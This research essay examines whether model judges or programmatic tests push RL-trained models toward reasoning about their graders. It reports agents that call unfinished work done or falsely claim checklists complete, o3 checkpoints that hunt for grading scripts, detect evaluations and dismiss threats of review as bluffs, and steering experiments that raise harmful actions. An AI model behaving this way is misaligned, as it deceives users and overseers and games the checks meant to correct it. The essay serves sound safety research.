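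With the original judges, a policy can average at most 0.70 if the prompt gives no clue to which judge applies, so knowing the judges would not help it. If an imperfect clue, such as the way the request is formatted, points to the right judge with probability $c$, a policy that follows it averages $0.45 + 0.45c$. A clue that is right three times out of four therefore raises the average to about 0.79, a gain of 0.09. If the clue is right less than 56 percent of the time, the policy does better to ignore it and always write long answers.

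The gain from knowing the judge also shrinks if one judge does most of the scoring. If judge A scores only one answer in ten, always writing long answers earns an average of 0.86, so knowing the judge would add only 0.04. A compromise that scores well with both judges has the same effect. If a long answer that opens with a two-line summary got 0.85 from both, knowing the judge would add only 0.05. Reasoning about the judge also has drawbacks, especially where training penalizes length, and training would favor it only if the gain outweighed them.

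OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded, even though the model could tell which prompts those were. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful. During training, a reward meant to encourage this personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, answers with these words scored higher than answers to the same problems without them. A model presumably assigned this reward, since a program can't check for playfulness. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. Yet as mentions of the creatures became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them.

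If nothing in training penalized goblins elsewhere, the formula makes this unsurprising. Always mentioning goblins would have earned as much reward as mentioning them only when the Nerdy reward applied, so the model would have gained nothing by using the clue. But the habit still depended strongly on context. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. Some of that gap probably comes from the playful instructions themselves. GPT-5.5, a later model, never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. OpenAI found many goblins in the example answers it used to train that model. A habit can therefore continue after the reward that started it is gone, if developers reuse a model's answers as examples for the next model.

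### Rubrics for each task and rotating judges

Even when each request has its own rubric, most of a good rubric follows from the request. When a user asks for five obscure artifacts from different cultures, the rubric will check for five artifacts and different cultures, and a policy that does what the user asked will satisfy those items. Modeling the grader helps only where the rubric rewards things the user didn't ask for, and only if those extras vary between requests and the request contains some clue to them. If every rubric rewards a confident tone, the policy learns that tone as a habit and doesn't need to model the grader.

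Rubrics can also vary while the same model, with the same biases, applies them all. A policy could then earn, under each of thousands of different rubrics, the bonus that Xu and colleagues measured, just by adding one sentence that claims careful revision. Developers could estimate how much their rubrics differ in practice by writing answers in a few fixed styles, scoring them under every rubric and computing $V$.

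Rotating judges can either instill fixed habits or teach the policy to model the grader, depending on how developers assign them. If developers pick the judge at random for each answer and nothing in the prompt reveals the choice, training selects for whatever the judges score highly on average. In the two-judge example, the policy would write long answers every time, even though judge A favors short ones. Biases that all the judges share would remain. But if developers assign one judge to emails and another to essays, or if each judge's tasks have a recognizable format, rotation rewards the policy for telling the judges apart.

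Even then, the policy may not need a model of either judge. Two habits, keeping emails short and keeping essays long, are enough to earn the full 0.90. A positive $V$ means that varying the behavior increases reward, which doesn't imply that reasoning about the judge does. Whether training produces many separate habits or one general method for guessing what graders want depends on how easily it can produce each.

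### When general reasoning beats a stock of habits

The toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post by Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, describes this competition with an equation. On each task, the policy's expected reward is

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the policy reasons about reward, $s$ is the average reward of those attempts, and $\ell$ is the average reward of all the others. Training raises $p$ as long as $s$ is greater than $\ell$. But $s$ and $\ell$ also grow with practice, and each grows faster the more often the policy makes attempts of that kind. Either kind can eventually reach a perfect score.

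Training on a single task favors habits when the policy rarely reasons about reward. If it does so in 1% of its attempts, it practices ordinary attempts 99 times as often. Ordinary attempts can then come to score as well before reasoning about reward becomes common, even if they scored much lower at first. After that, training no longer favors reasoning about reward.

More tasks can reverse the outcome. Suppose that what the policy learns from reasoning about reward transfers fully between tasks, while its ordinary skills don't transfer at all. If 1% of attempts on each task involve reasoning about reward, those attempts all improve the same skill, so with 99 tasks it gets as much practice as the ordinary skill for any one task. If only one attempt in a thousand involves such reasoning, it takes about a thousand tasks for the two skills to get equal practice.

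This calculation is rough, but Meinke's simulations show a similar pattern. They allow partial carry-over, give tasks different starting points and run with up to 10,000 tasks. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more tasks are needed before it becomes dominant, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. So in *Physics of RL*, reasoning that is very rare before training can still become dominant if training is varied enough. This result assumes that such reasoning leads to higher reward on average and carries over at least as well as the ordinary skills.

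Meinke calls the ordinary skills "local" because they tend to help only on tasks like the ones where the policy learned them, but that assumption fails when the same judge grades every task, because a phrase that pleases the judge helps on all of them. Adding more tasks then reinforces the phrase as much as it reinforces reasoning about reward. A reply to the post makes a related point about arithmetic, which also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. For judged training, then, the number of different tasks matters less than the number of different ways of grading them.

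Two possible changes to the toy model would have opposite effects. Meinke notes that reasoning about reward would win more easily if skill at the task also helped the attempts that use it. The other change, suggested in the reply that mentions arithmetic, is to give such reasoning a disadvantage for its extra step. If it merely builds on ordinary skill, training might do better to improve that skill and skip the step. Meinke proposes measuring these quantities in small language models before drawing conclusions about large ones. Until someone does, the toy model is most useful for identifying which quantities matter.

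### Habits that respond to context

One reply to nostalgebraist questions whether the distinction between habits and pursuit will last. More varied training would probably tie habits more closely to features of the situation that the network already tracks. The reply compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of brains as collections of many simple reflexes. On this view, the two habits of short emails and long essays are an early stage. As more conditions are added (short for an impatient reader, longer if the reader is an expert, longer still if the question has several parts), the collection of habits eventually starts to function as a model of the grader.

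An unfamiliar grader would still reveal the difference between fixed habits and a model of the grader. Suppose a policy's instructions state that a new judge penalizes long answers to experts, which every judge in training rewarded. A policy with only fixed habits would still write long answers to experts, however many conditions those habits depend on, while a policy that models what graders reward could use the new information to write shorter ones. Adding conditions therefore makes habits harder to recognize in ordinary use, but they remain distinct from grader modeling.

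Schoen's more fundamental objection is that models do adapt to what they believe graders want. Schoen, who co-wrote the paper on metagaming, cites the experiments with opposite beliefs as evidence. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at length about what the situation was really about in nearly any interaction, especially one that touched on reward. It guessed, several levels deep, at what its makers would want it to think they wanted. A model that had learned only reflexes would be unlikely to reason this way, though this doesn't show whether judges or programs encouraged the reasoning.

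In reply, Nostalgebraist did not dispute Schoen's main point. The essay accepts that models pursue rewards flexibly in some settings, and proposes that they do so when a task looks like it will be graded, with a clear goal and a score at the end. Its claim about habits covers the behavior users see every day. Schoen answered that this claim was far weaker than the one the essay seems to make. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it makes the role of judges less clear, because a policy could have learned to recognize graded tasks from any kind of grader. A request graded by a model judge in training may also look like an ordinary conversation to the policy.

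Some of nostalgebraist's experience suggests that models will pursue a judge's score when they can see it. When nostalgebraist gave Claude models a number to raise, they fixated on it and found solutions that raised the number but missed its purpose. The number often came from a model judge, sometimes a copy of the model doing the work. Nostalgebraist then removed the scores and gave the model the judge's rubric as a guide. The results were perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standard but much closer to the real goal. These trials were informal and changed more than one thing, since the model lost the score but gained the rubric, along with a request to use its own judgment and not apply the rubric literally. Still, they suggest that a model can know a rubric without exploiting it, at least when the user asks it to treat the rubric as a guide.

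### The dispute over agents that oversell

Both sides claim support from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt about working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. In its reports, it listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down what was missing. It tended to skip difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not.

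In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

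Greenblatt tried to fix such behavior by telling the model to work thoroughly, then giving it a checklist to complete before stopping, then requiring it to have another AI review its work. The model excused unfinished work by citing time limits that did not exist, or by calling the missing parts future work or documented limitations. If it had a budget, it used the budget as a reason to stop. When it could exit only by stating that it had completed the checklist, it sometimes said so falsely. Its excuses often satisfied AI reviewers, but it responded much more readily when a human even hinted that something was missing.

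Nostalgebraist interprets the behavior as a reflex, because the same surface behavior persists even when the user plainly dislikes it and the model can say so. Schoen cites Greenblatt's experience as evidence that models cheat for reward fairly often in everyday coding. Greenblatt's interpretation draws on both views. Redwood Research calls the behavior "apparent-success-seeking", meaning a fairly general tendency to make work look successful, but suggests that much of it, perhaps most, comes from a mix of motivations that did well in training rather than from one coherent aim. Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade work that is hard to check.

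The model found a new excuse to stop each time Greenblatt ruled out an old one. This is hard to explain as a single reflex and looks like a constant goal with adjustable means, but a fixed tendency to stop, combined with a general ability to write plausible explanations, would produce much the same record. The model's different response to humans and AI reviewers is closer to what the test requires, since it shows behavior changing with the audience. But training also gives models plenty of separate practice in obeying people, which alone could explain the difference.

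These observations can't settle the question, because Greenblatt wasn't testing how the model's beliefs about its reviewers affected its behavior. They also come from unusual use, with agents working alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, where it can be hard to tell cheating from failure. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same task and tell it, in some runs, that the reviewer ignores written reports and only runs the program. If the agent oversold its work just as much in those runs, that would favor habit. If it put less effort into its report and more into the program, it would be adapting to the reviewer.

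### The missing attacks on judges

Nostalgebraist wrote the essay after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. In one, an OpenAI model trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws. A reader of the essay wondered why models didn't attack judges too, for example by hiding text in an answer to trick the judge into awarding full marks. As far as the reader knew, no major developer had reported its models attempting this during training on conversation.

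If a few phrases earn nearly the maximum score from a judge, an attack can add little. The reader doubted that judges are so easy to satisfy, because models trained that way would barely engage with what users ask. Judges must also respond to substance, which should leave room for an attack to raise the score. Perhaps models can't yet fool a judge completely and gain nothing from partial success. Either way, the reader saw a problem for nostalgebraist's theory. Training on conversation is also graded, so if models don't pursue reward ruthlessly there, the perception of being graded can't by itself be what makes them do so.

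A difference in feedback may explain part of the puzzle. An agent that fails to get into a server can read the error message and try something else within the same task. A judge usually reads the answer only after the policy has finished, so an attack on it has to work the first time, without feedback. The policy learns from the judge's verdicts through weight updates over many rounds of training, which favor tricks that work repeatedly.

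Memorized filler earned top scores from Tan and colleagues' judge without any deliberate attack. A policy that can get full marks on any question with such filler gains nothing from knowing more about its judge.

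## The case that verifiable rewards do it as much or more

Stock filler rarely passes a hidden test, because the test checks for something specific to its task. If the request doesn't specify what the test checks, the policy's whole reward depends on guessing it correctly, however useful its answer would be to the user. Programmatic graders could therefore give a policy as much reason to model its grader as model judges do, or more.

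### Guessing a date format

Suppose a request consists of a letter dated March 4, 2026, and the instruction "return the date". A hidden test compares the answer, character by character, with 2026-03-04. The policy samples four answers, all with the right date. A judge that checks only whether the date is right is given the same four answers.

| | 2026-03-04 | March 4, 2026 | 4 March 2026 | Mar 4, 2026 |
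| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden test's score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Judge's score | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any of these answers would work for the user, so the update from the test depends entirely on the format. This reverses the earlier example of four correct answers, because here the test is the biased grader. A policy that returns 2026-03-04 has done the task without exploiting the test, so it is not even one of Byrnes's literal genies.

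If every test in training requires the same format, the policy can learn that format as a fixed habit. A model of the grader helps only if the tests differ. Suppose half of them accept only 2026-03-04, 30% accept only "March 4, 2026" and 20% accept only "4 March 2026". The best fixed habit earns 0.5 on average, and a policy that always correctly predicts the accepted format earns 1. Predicting the format therefore adds 0.5 to the average reward, compared with 0.2 in the example with two judges that scored length differently.

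A judge could also favor some formats, but probably less strongly. If it gave 0.9 to its favorite format and 0.8 to the others, with the same 50/30/20 split, knowing the favorite would raise the average score by only 0.05. The smaller gap doesn't by itself weaken the effect on training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The size of the preference matters only if the judge's scores also vary for other reasons. If differences in wording add a spread of 0.1, for example, the favorite format's average advantage falls from 1.73 to roughly 0.7. Once all the dates are right, an exact-match test has no other source of variation, so the advantage of the format it accepts stays at 1.73.

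The policy also needs some clue to the format. If the letter belongs to a file where all the other dates look like 2026-03-04, matching them is good work, and the user would want it too. A case rewards modeling the grader in particular only when the clue is about the test. For example, the request might be laid out like a well-known benchmark whose answer keys use that format, while the user's own file has American dates throughout.

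Real answer keys contain such accidents. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes training a model to extract facts from text, where the key for one example spells an Afghan province "paktya". By the author's count, 197 of the 4,822 items use that spelling and the rest use "paktia". On those 197, an exact-match reward would fail a model for writing the usual spelling. But a policy that always wrote "paktia" would match the key about 96% of the time, so modeling the grader could add at most about 4 percentage points, and only if something in the text indicated which spelling the key used. Otherwise the odd spelling is noise. The author's remedy is to accept both spellings or deduct a little for the less desirable one.

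### When a rubric is harder to guess than a test

One reply to nostalgebraist's essay on graded episodes suggests that rich rubrics might make a policy less inclined to guess at its grader. The writer supposes that most of the normal, helpful behavior of coding agents also comes from reinforcement learning, but with more complex graders and realistic prompts, some of which start in the middle of a real coding session. A policy has a hard time guessing what such a grader rewards. At one end of the spectrum the writer describes, the agent can guess what earns reward and does everything it can to get it. At the other end, it assumes the reward is some mix of criteria that reflect what the user wants, and the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants.

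Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose a rubric has ten items, and an agent that simply does a good job for the user satisfies eight or nine of them. An agent that tries to guess the items and works only on those might identify six, so serving the user scores higher. With the date test, an agent that serves the user without thinking about the test passes half the time, but a good guesser passes more often.

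However, an agent can do a good job for the user and also guess at the one or two rubric items it is still missing. Rubrics usually give partial credit, so each correct guess raises the score, whereas getting only part of an exact-match answer right adds nothing. A rich rubric therefore makes it a bad idea to guess instead of serving the user, but doing both may still raise the score. The gain from guessing depends on how many items a good answer would miss.

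In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), one agent explores a codebase, reads the description of a requested change and writes a rubric for it. The rubric covers which files should change, whether the change matches the specification, the integrity of the work and how the code should behave when it runs. A judge then grades another agent's patch against the rubric without running any code. The agent writing the patch can explore the same codebase, so it can satisfy much of the rubric by studying the task rather than modeling the grader. Hidden tests for the same change might depend on a function name that appears nowhere in the request, which the agent would have to guess.

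Another reader of nostalgebraist's essay gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Sol the same loosely specified programming tasks, with instructions to do research first and review their own work repeatedly. The results fit the reply's argument. Opus worked for about 90 minutes and followed the instructions. Sol finished in about 30 and skipped much of the research and review, but its product had all the required features, with a rough interface. The reader suspected that Sol's training had checked for features and that Anthropic's had included a judge that assessed whether the work showed effort. Both suspicions are guesses about undisclosed training, and the models differ in many other ways.

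### The withheld-criterion hypothesis

The date test and the ten-item rubric suggest a different explanation from either "judges do it" or "programs do it". Perhaps what matters is how much of the criterion the developers withhold from the policy, and whether a program or a model applies it matters little. Each kind of grader can apply a criterion that the request states or one that it leaves out:

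| | The request states the criterion | The request leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | "Return the date as YYYY-MM-DD", scored by exact match | "Return the date", scored by the same exact match |
| Model judge | A request for a report, with the judge's rubric attached | The same request and rubric, but only the judge sees the rubric |

If the hypothesis is right, policies trained on the right-hand column should model their graders more than those trained on the left-hand column, and the row should make little difference. If the case against judges is right, the row should make a large difference instead.

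A withheld criterion rewards modeling the grader only if it varies between tasks and leaves clues that the model can use. Otherwise, a fixed habit would earn as much reward. The "paktya" spelling varies between tasks but may leave no clue.

A program makes it possible to control how much of the criterion stays hidden. Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for training models, set up writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as that each sentence must have 8 to 15 words and start with a different letter. The reward also includes a bonus for a hidden word, which the model never hears about:

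$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

Raising $w$ moves more of the reward into the part the model has to discover, so the model can increase its reward by inserting the hidden word even where this spoils the visible task. Prime Intellect varied conditions such as how often the model uses the word naturally and how hard the visible task is. A test of the withheld-criterion hypothesis would also have to change the hidden word from task to task and include some clue to it in the prompt, because with a single word the model could earn the reward just by making a habit of using it.

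In practice, part of either kind of grader is hidden from the policy. Developers hide tests on purpose, because an agent that can see them may write code that handles only the tested inputs. They can show a policy a judge's whole rubric, but not the judge's biases, which they don't fully know themselves. So even if the hypothesis is true, judged rewards could still produce more grader-modeling on average if judges' biases are the larger hidden part. For coding agents, verifiable rewards could just as well produce more, because the requests these agents receive often leave out the details that tests check.

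### Metagaming during o3's training

The metagaming study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, which OpenAI published in March 2026, is the most detailed account of a model coming to reason about grading in a real training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from successive points in a capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They tested the checkpoints on alignment evaluations, which put a model in a staged situation where it might lie, cheat or hold back, and on capability evaluations, which were OpenAI's own hard engineering tasks.

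The study reports two measures. *Alignment-evaluation awareness* means that the model's written reasoning identifies the situation as a test of its alignment. This rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations, even though the run didn't train on alignment environments. It stayed at zero throughout on the capability evaluations, which were engineering tasks. The broader measure is metagaming, which another model flagged by reading the reasoning. It rose on both sets of evaluations.

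Only the broader measure is directly relevant to verifiable rewards, because a policy can speculate about hidden tests without wondering whether someone is testing its honesty. The jump to 20.6% is more striking, but it doesn't measure how often the model thought about its grader while programming.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the model mentioned graders more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this in a scenario where the model has to record measurements from a treatment plant that exceed a required limit, and can falsify them. Metagaming increased steadily there while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Later checkpoints also seem to have become more inclined to bring up tests, rather than just better at spotting them. When asked afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use, they did not do significantly better than earlier checkpoints.

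The model's reasoning also depended on its incentives. In one version of a scenario, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. Its awareness of being evaluated rose over training in this version, under many definitions of awareness. It did not rise in a version where scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment, although the model is told outright in both versions that it is being evaluated.

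The model's actions changed too, as it increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints from the same run and found both early and late ones opening grading scripts or searching for them, in up to a third of samples on tests designed to measure reward-seeking. In one transcript, which they say they chose because it was striking, a model found that a hidden file checked for a certain string-parsing pattern and added the pattern to its code. This is grader-modeling aimed at a program, and it closely resembles the date example because the required pattern had nothing to do with the task and the model could learn of it only by looking at the grader.

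Successful reward hacking remained very low in all the training environments over this stretch, as far as OpenAI could observe, which is evidence against the idea that the model reasoned about graders because it had learned to cheat them. If reasoning about the grader earned reward, it mostly did so without exploits, perhaps by helping the model choose among legitimate answers. Schoen has since said that such reasoning does seem to lead to higher reward by the end of training. Schoen also accepts part of another explanation, that a model may bring up the grader as an excuse for something it was already inclined to do. In that case, some of the metagaming would be a by-product of the behavior rather than its cause.

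Safety training reduced metagaming in some scenarios and increased it in another. On an impossible programming task, which tests whether the model falsely claims to have finished, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the late checkpoint and the released o3. In the treatment-plant scenario it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the scenario where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Since the study measured only written reasoning, a fall could mean that the model stopped thinking about oversight or that it stopped writing those thoughts down. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, though these may come from different models.

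### Where the metagaming appeared

Schoen's answers to readers' questions about the study allow a rough test of the withheld-criterion hypothesis. Schoen said that on ordinary requests such as "fix the bugs in this codebase", the reasoning was often just as focused on what a grader might check, what hidden tests might cover and how someone had probably implemented them. Very simple Python exercises produced almost none of this. The hypothesis predicts this difference, because a request to fix bugs leaves much more unspecified than a short exercise does.

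The model also almost never metagamed in about 100 scenarios where the user explicitly permits something that might otherwise seem alarming, such as deleting a directory. The one exception was a request for a convincing phishing email, supposedly for a training course. Again, the model speculated about grading where it was unclear what a grader would reward.

But the model also rarely metagamed when someone asked it an open question about AI research, such as how to design a system that combines vision, language and audio. Such a question leaves the criterion about as open as possible, so if an open criterion were enough to prompt reasoning about the grader, that reasoning should have appeared here. Schoen suggests imagining a model that has seen only capability tasks with rewards for outcomes, and asking when thinking about feedback would have helped it. On this account, the model speculates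 about graders when the task both resembles its training and leaves the criterion open, and a chat question meets only the second condition.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that coding in particular might encourage reward-seeking because coding environments often contain clear cues about what the grader checks, such as unit tests, which makes acting on those cues especially useful. Even when a test is hidden, it checks something well defined, and file names, existing tests and error messages can hint at what that is. A task contains fewer clues about a judge's taste in reports, though a model may have learned a good deal about that taste from its training data.

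The same researchers tested checkpoints from the run with documents that gave a code grader beliefs opposite to those of users or OpenAI's leadership. On average across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results stayed flat or changed less. So training seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular, and not just the model's responsiveness to the documents. But the fictional code grader may not resemble whatever trained the checkpoints.

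### A reward hint in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test with the same family of checkpoints. The prompt contains an instruction about what number to output and a stray field hinting that an odd number will earn reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint. It was higher for the late checkpoint than for the early one or the released o3.

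*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* renames the field to test whether the model follows the hint only because it stands out in a short prompt and so seems meant to be used. The meaning of the field mattered as well as its presence. The model followed the hint increasingly often as training went on when the field had a name such as "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when the name was one such as "cost" or "loss", for which a high value is bad.

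The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in an esoteric programming language that is notoriously hard to read, working out what the code would print by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

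This test reveals the criterion, so it can't show that hidden criteria cause grader-modeling, but it does show what a policy might learn from them. If training often hides what earns reward, information about the grader becomes useful wherever it appears, and a policy that has learned this could keep acting on such information even against the user's instructions. A policy that had learned only to write a certain style of code would have no reason to decode the hint. However, the hint doesn't specify the kind of grader it describes, and the model's behavior can't show which kind of grader it was trained against when it learned to look for such information.

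### Who graded o3?

OpenAI's account of the metagaming study does not report how much of the run's reward came from programs and how much from model judges. This omission seriously weakens o3 as evidence for either side. "Capabilities-focused" describes the purpose of the training, which could have included tasks graded by model judges as well as mathematics and code checked by programs.

Other sources give only hints. Schoen, who described model-written rubrics as apparently standard practice in the reply to nostalgebraist, would also be fairly surprised if AI developers never used model graders for something like software design. But Schoen was writing in 2026 about the industry in general, and o3 is an older model. OpenAI's documentation for customers who want to train its models lists both kinds of grader, including programs that measure how closely two texts match and models that assign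 a score, but it doesn't show which kind the company used for o3. In the notes to an interview in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the writer described rubrics for each prompt as the research area they were hearing the most about. o3 already existed at the time of the interview, so some of the enthusiasm for rubrics may have come too late to affect its training.

The model's own speculation does not settle the question either. In the examples that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions possible hidden tests in one scenario. In another, it speculates about whether a language model will score how believable the answer is, and then about whether the scoring looks for certain keywords. The model evidently represented several kinds of grader, but it could have learned about them from its reward, from files it encountered during training, or from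 earlier training text about machine learning.

The study therefore shows that reasoning about graders can grow during capability training without much successful cheating. That counts against the idea that such reasoning develops only with exploitable judges of style. The results would be strong evidence that verifiable rewards alone can produce it if programs graded most of the run, but would fit the case against judges just as well if judges graded much of it.

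### Steering toward an automated grader

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) changed what kind of grader a model represents and observed its behavior. The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts with the same task in each pair. One prompt said that a script would verify the answer, and the other said that a human would evaluate it. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and averaged the differences between pairs to get a direction in activation space. While the model worked on other tests, they added this direction to one layer of the network, or subtracted it to push toward the human evaluator.

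Pushing toward the script made the model worse on several tests. In staged company scenarios, it became more likely to cause a person's death or leak secrets. In text adventure games, it killed more and sought more power. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave more answers it knew to be false. In some cases it reasoned that the question looked like trivia and that it should give the popular misconception, because that is often the "right" answer in trivia. Much as in the date example, the model knew the true answer but gave the one it expected an answer key to contain.

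Other results showed the opposite effect or no clear effect. In the text adventures, the push toward the script reduced deception and manipulation. In a scenario that invites blackmail, it slightly improved the model's behavior. Against a strong chess program, the model thought more about cheating but did not clearly cheat more. On programming tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, the push toward the *human* evaluator increased cheating, and the model often explained to the user at length what it had done and why. That push also made the model more inclined to flatter. Scores on a programming benchmark with hidden tests hardly differed in either direction.

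The researchers consider two interpretations. The steering may give the model information about what a grader is likely to reward, or it may switch the model into a different character that it associates with automatically scored tasks. They favor the second, since it is hard to see why a script would reward killing an employee. In the discussion, one of them said that Qwen doesn't seem to reason about the grader much, and guessed that almost all of the effect comes from bad habits that the context sets off. If so, the experiment shows that signs of a program grader can trigger learned behavior, but not that the model adapts to the grader.

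A commenter noticed that the prompts vary two things together. They change who evaluates the answer, and they also change what the evaluator looks for, since a script checks correctness while a human rates overall quality. To separate the two, the commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of machine or human ($M$, $H$) with correctness or quality ($C$, $Q$), and computed

$$\text{evaluator} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(MC-HC)+(MQ-HQ)\right]$$

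$$\text{criterion} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(MC-MQ)+(HC-HQ)\right]$$

where each pair of letters stands for the average activations on those prompts. The two directions add up to $MC-HQ$, the contrast in the original experiment. The original direction resembled both of them, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.76 to the criterion and 0.66 to the evaluator. It had almost no similarity to a contrast between exploiting loopholes and cooperating, or between ruthless and ethical behavior.

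The commenter then removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each separately. In the table below, the number before each arrow comes from steering weakly toward the human evaluator or toward quality, and the number after it comes from steering with equal strength toward the machine or toward correctness. The last column measures how much better answers score under a stated grading rule than their general quality warrants.

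| Direction | Causes a death | Leaks secrets | Gap between score and quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.54 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 13 → 23 |
| Evaluator only | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 12 → 23 |
| Criterion only | 0.56 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 0.66 → 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.62 | 18 → 17 |

Harmful actions depended on the criterion, while pursuit of a higher score depended on the evaluator. The second result counts against the view that the type of grader makes no difference. However, the commenter called the work a bit rushed, and a stronger push in even a random direction changed the rates of harmful action by tens of percentage points. "Criterion" also means something different here than in the withheld-criterion hypothesis. Here it is whether the grader looks for "correctness" or "overall quality", and the prompts reveal neither the reference answer nor the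 standard of quality.

None of the main results involve a model judge. The researchers acknowledge that the human evaluator at one end of the contrast doesn't correspond to any realistic training setup. The commenter's prompts about a machine that rates overall quality come closest to describing a judge, but the researchers used them only to compute the directions. They plan to compare reward models, rubrics and scripts directly. In early results, a contrast between an AI reward model and a grading script also changed some of the model's behavior, but the researchers don't say which of the two made it behave worse.

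## What policies learn when they are trained against a judge

OpenAI has not said which graders it used for o3, but in many smaller experiments the researchers chose the judge and could check what the policy learned from it. The judge's scores nearly always go up during training. A policy can raise them by using tricks that work only on that judge, by using tricks that work on most judges, or by giving better answers. Scoring the same answers with a different judge helps distinguish these possibilities.

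### Swapping the judge

A judge's score is quality plus bias. Some of the bias is common to many judges and some is peculiar to one, so one can write the score from judge $k$ as

$$J_k = q + s + u_k$$

where $s$ is the shared bias and $u_k$ the peculiar one. Training against judge 1 can raise $J_1$ through any of these terms. If the gain came through $u_1$, it disappears when judge 2 reads the same answers, and it may turn into a loss if judge 2 happens to dislike the trick. If it came through $s$ or $q$, judge 2's score goes up as well. Separating those two takes a check that doesn't rely on a judge, such as an answer key or human raters.

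| What the policy learned | Training judge's score | Unused judge's score | Answer key or human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricks that work on one judge | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| Tricks that work on most judges | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Better answers | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Real runs mix all of these, and the mixture can change during training. A grader consists of a model, a prompt and often a rubric, so switching only to a different judge model doesn't remove any bias in the rubric.

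Swapping the judge shows whether the policy's answers score well only with the judge it was trained against, but not whether the policy represents that judge. A policy with no model of its judge might have a fixed habit, such as writing headings, that scores well with only that judge, while a policy with a detailed model might settle on a trick that scores well with every judge. Still, if all the gains were real improvements in quality, there would be little left for a model of the judge to explain.

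### Gains that disappear under another judge

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their "gold-standard" judge, treating its scores as the truth within the experiment. They used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges, and then trained three small open policies against those judges. Some of the judges gave scores without reasoning first. Most policies trained against them ended up with the top score of 9 from their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b's score for the same policies rose for a while and then fell steeply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but the fall still happened with the 14-billion-parameter judge, even when it was given a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request.

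Training with rubrics from the start produces the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to apply the rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult medical prompts from another source. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

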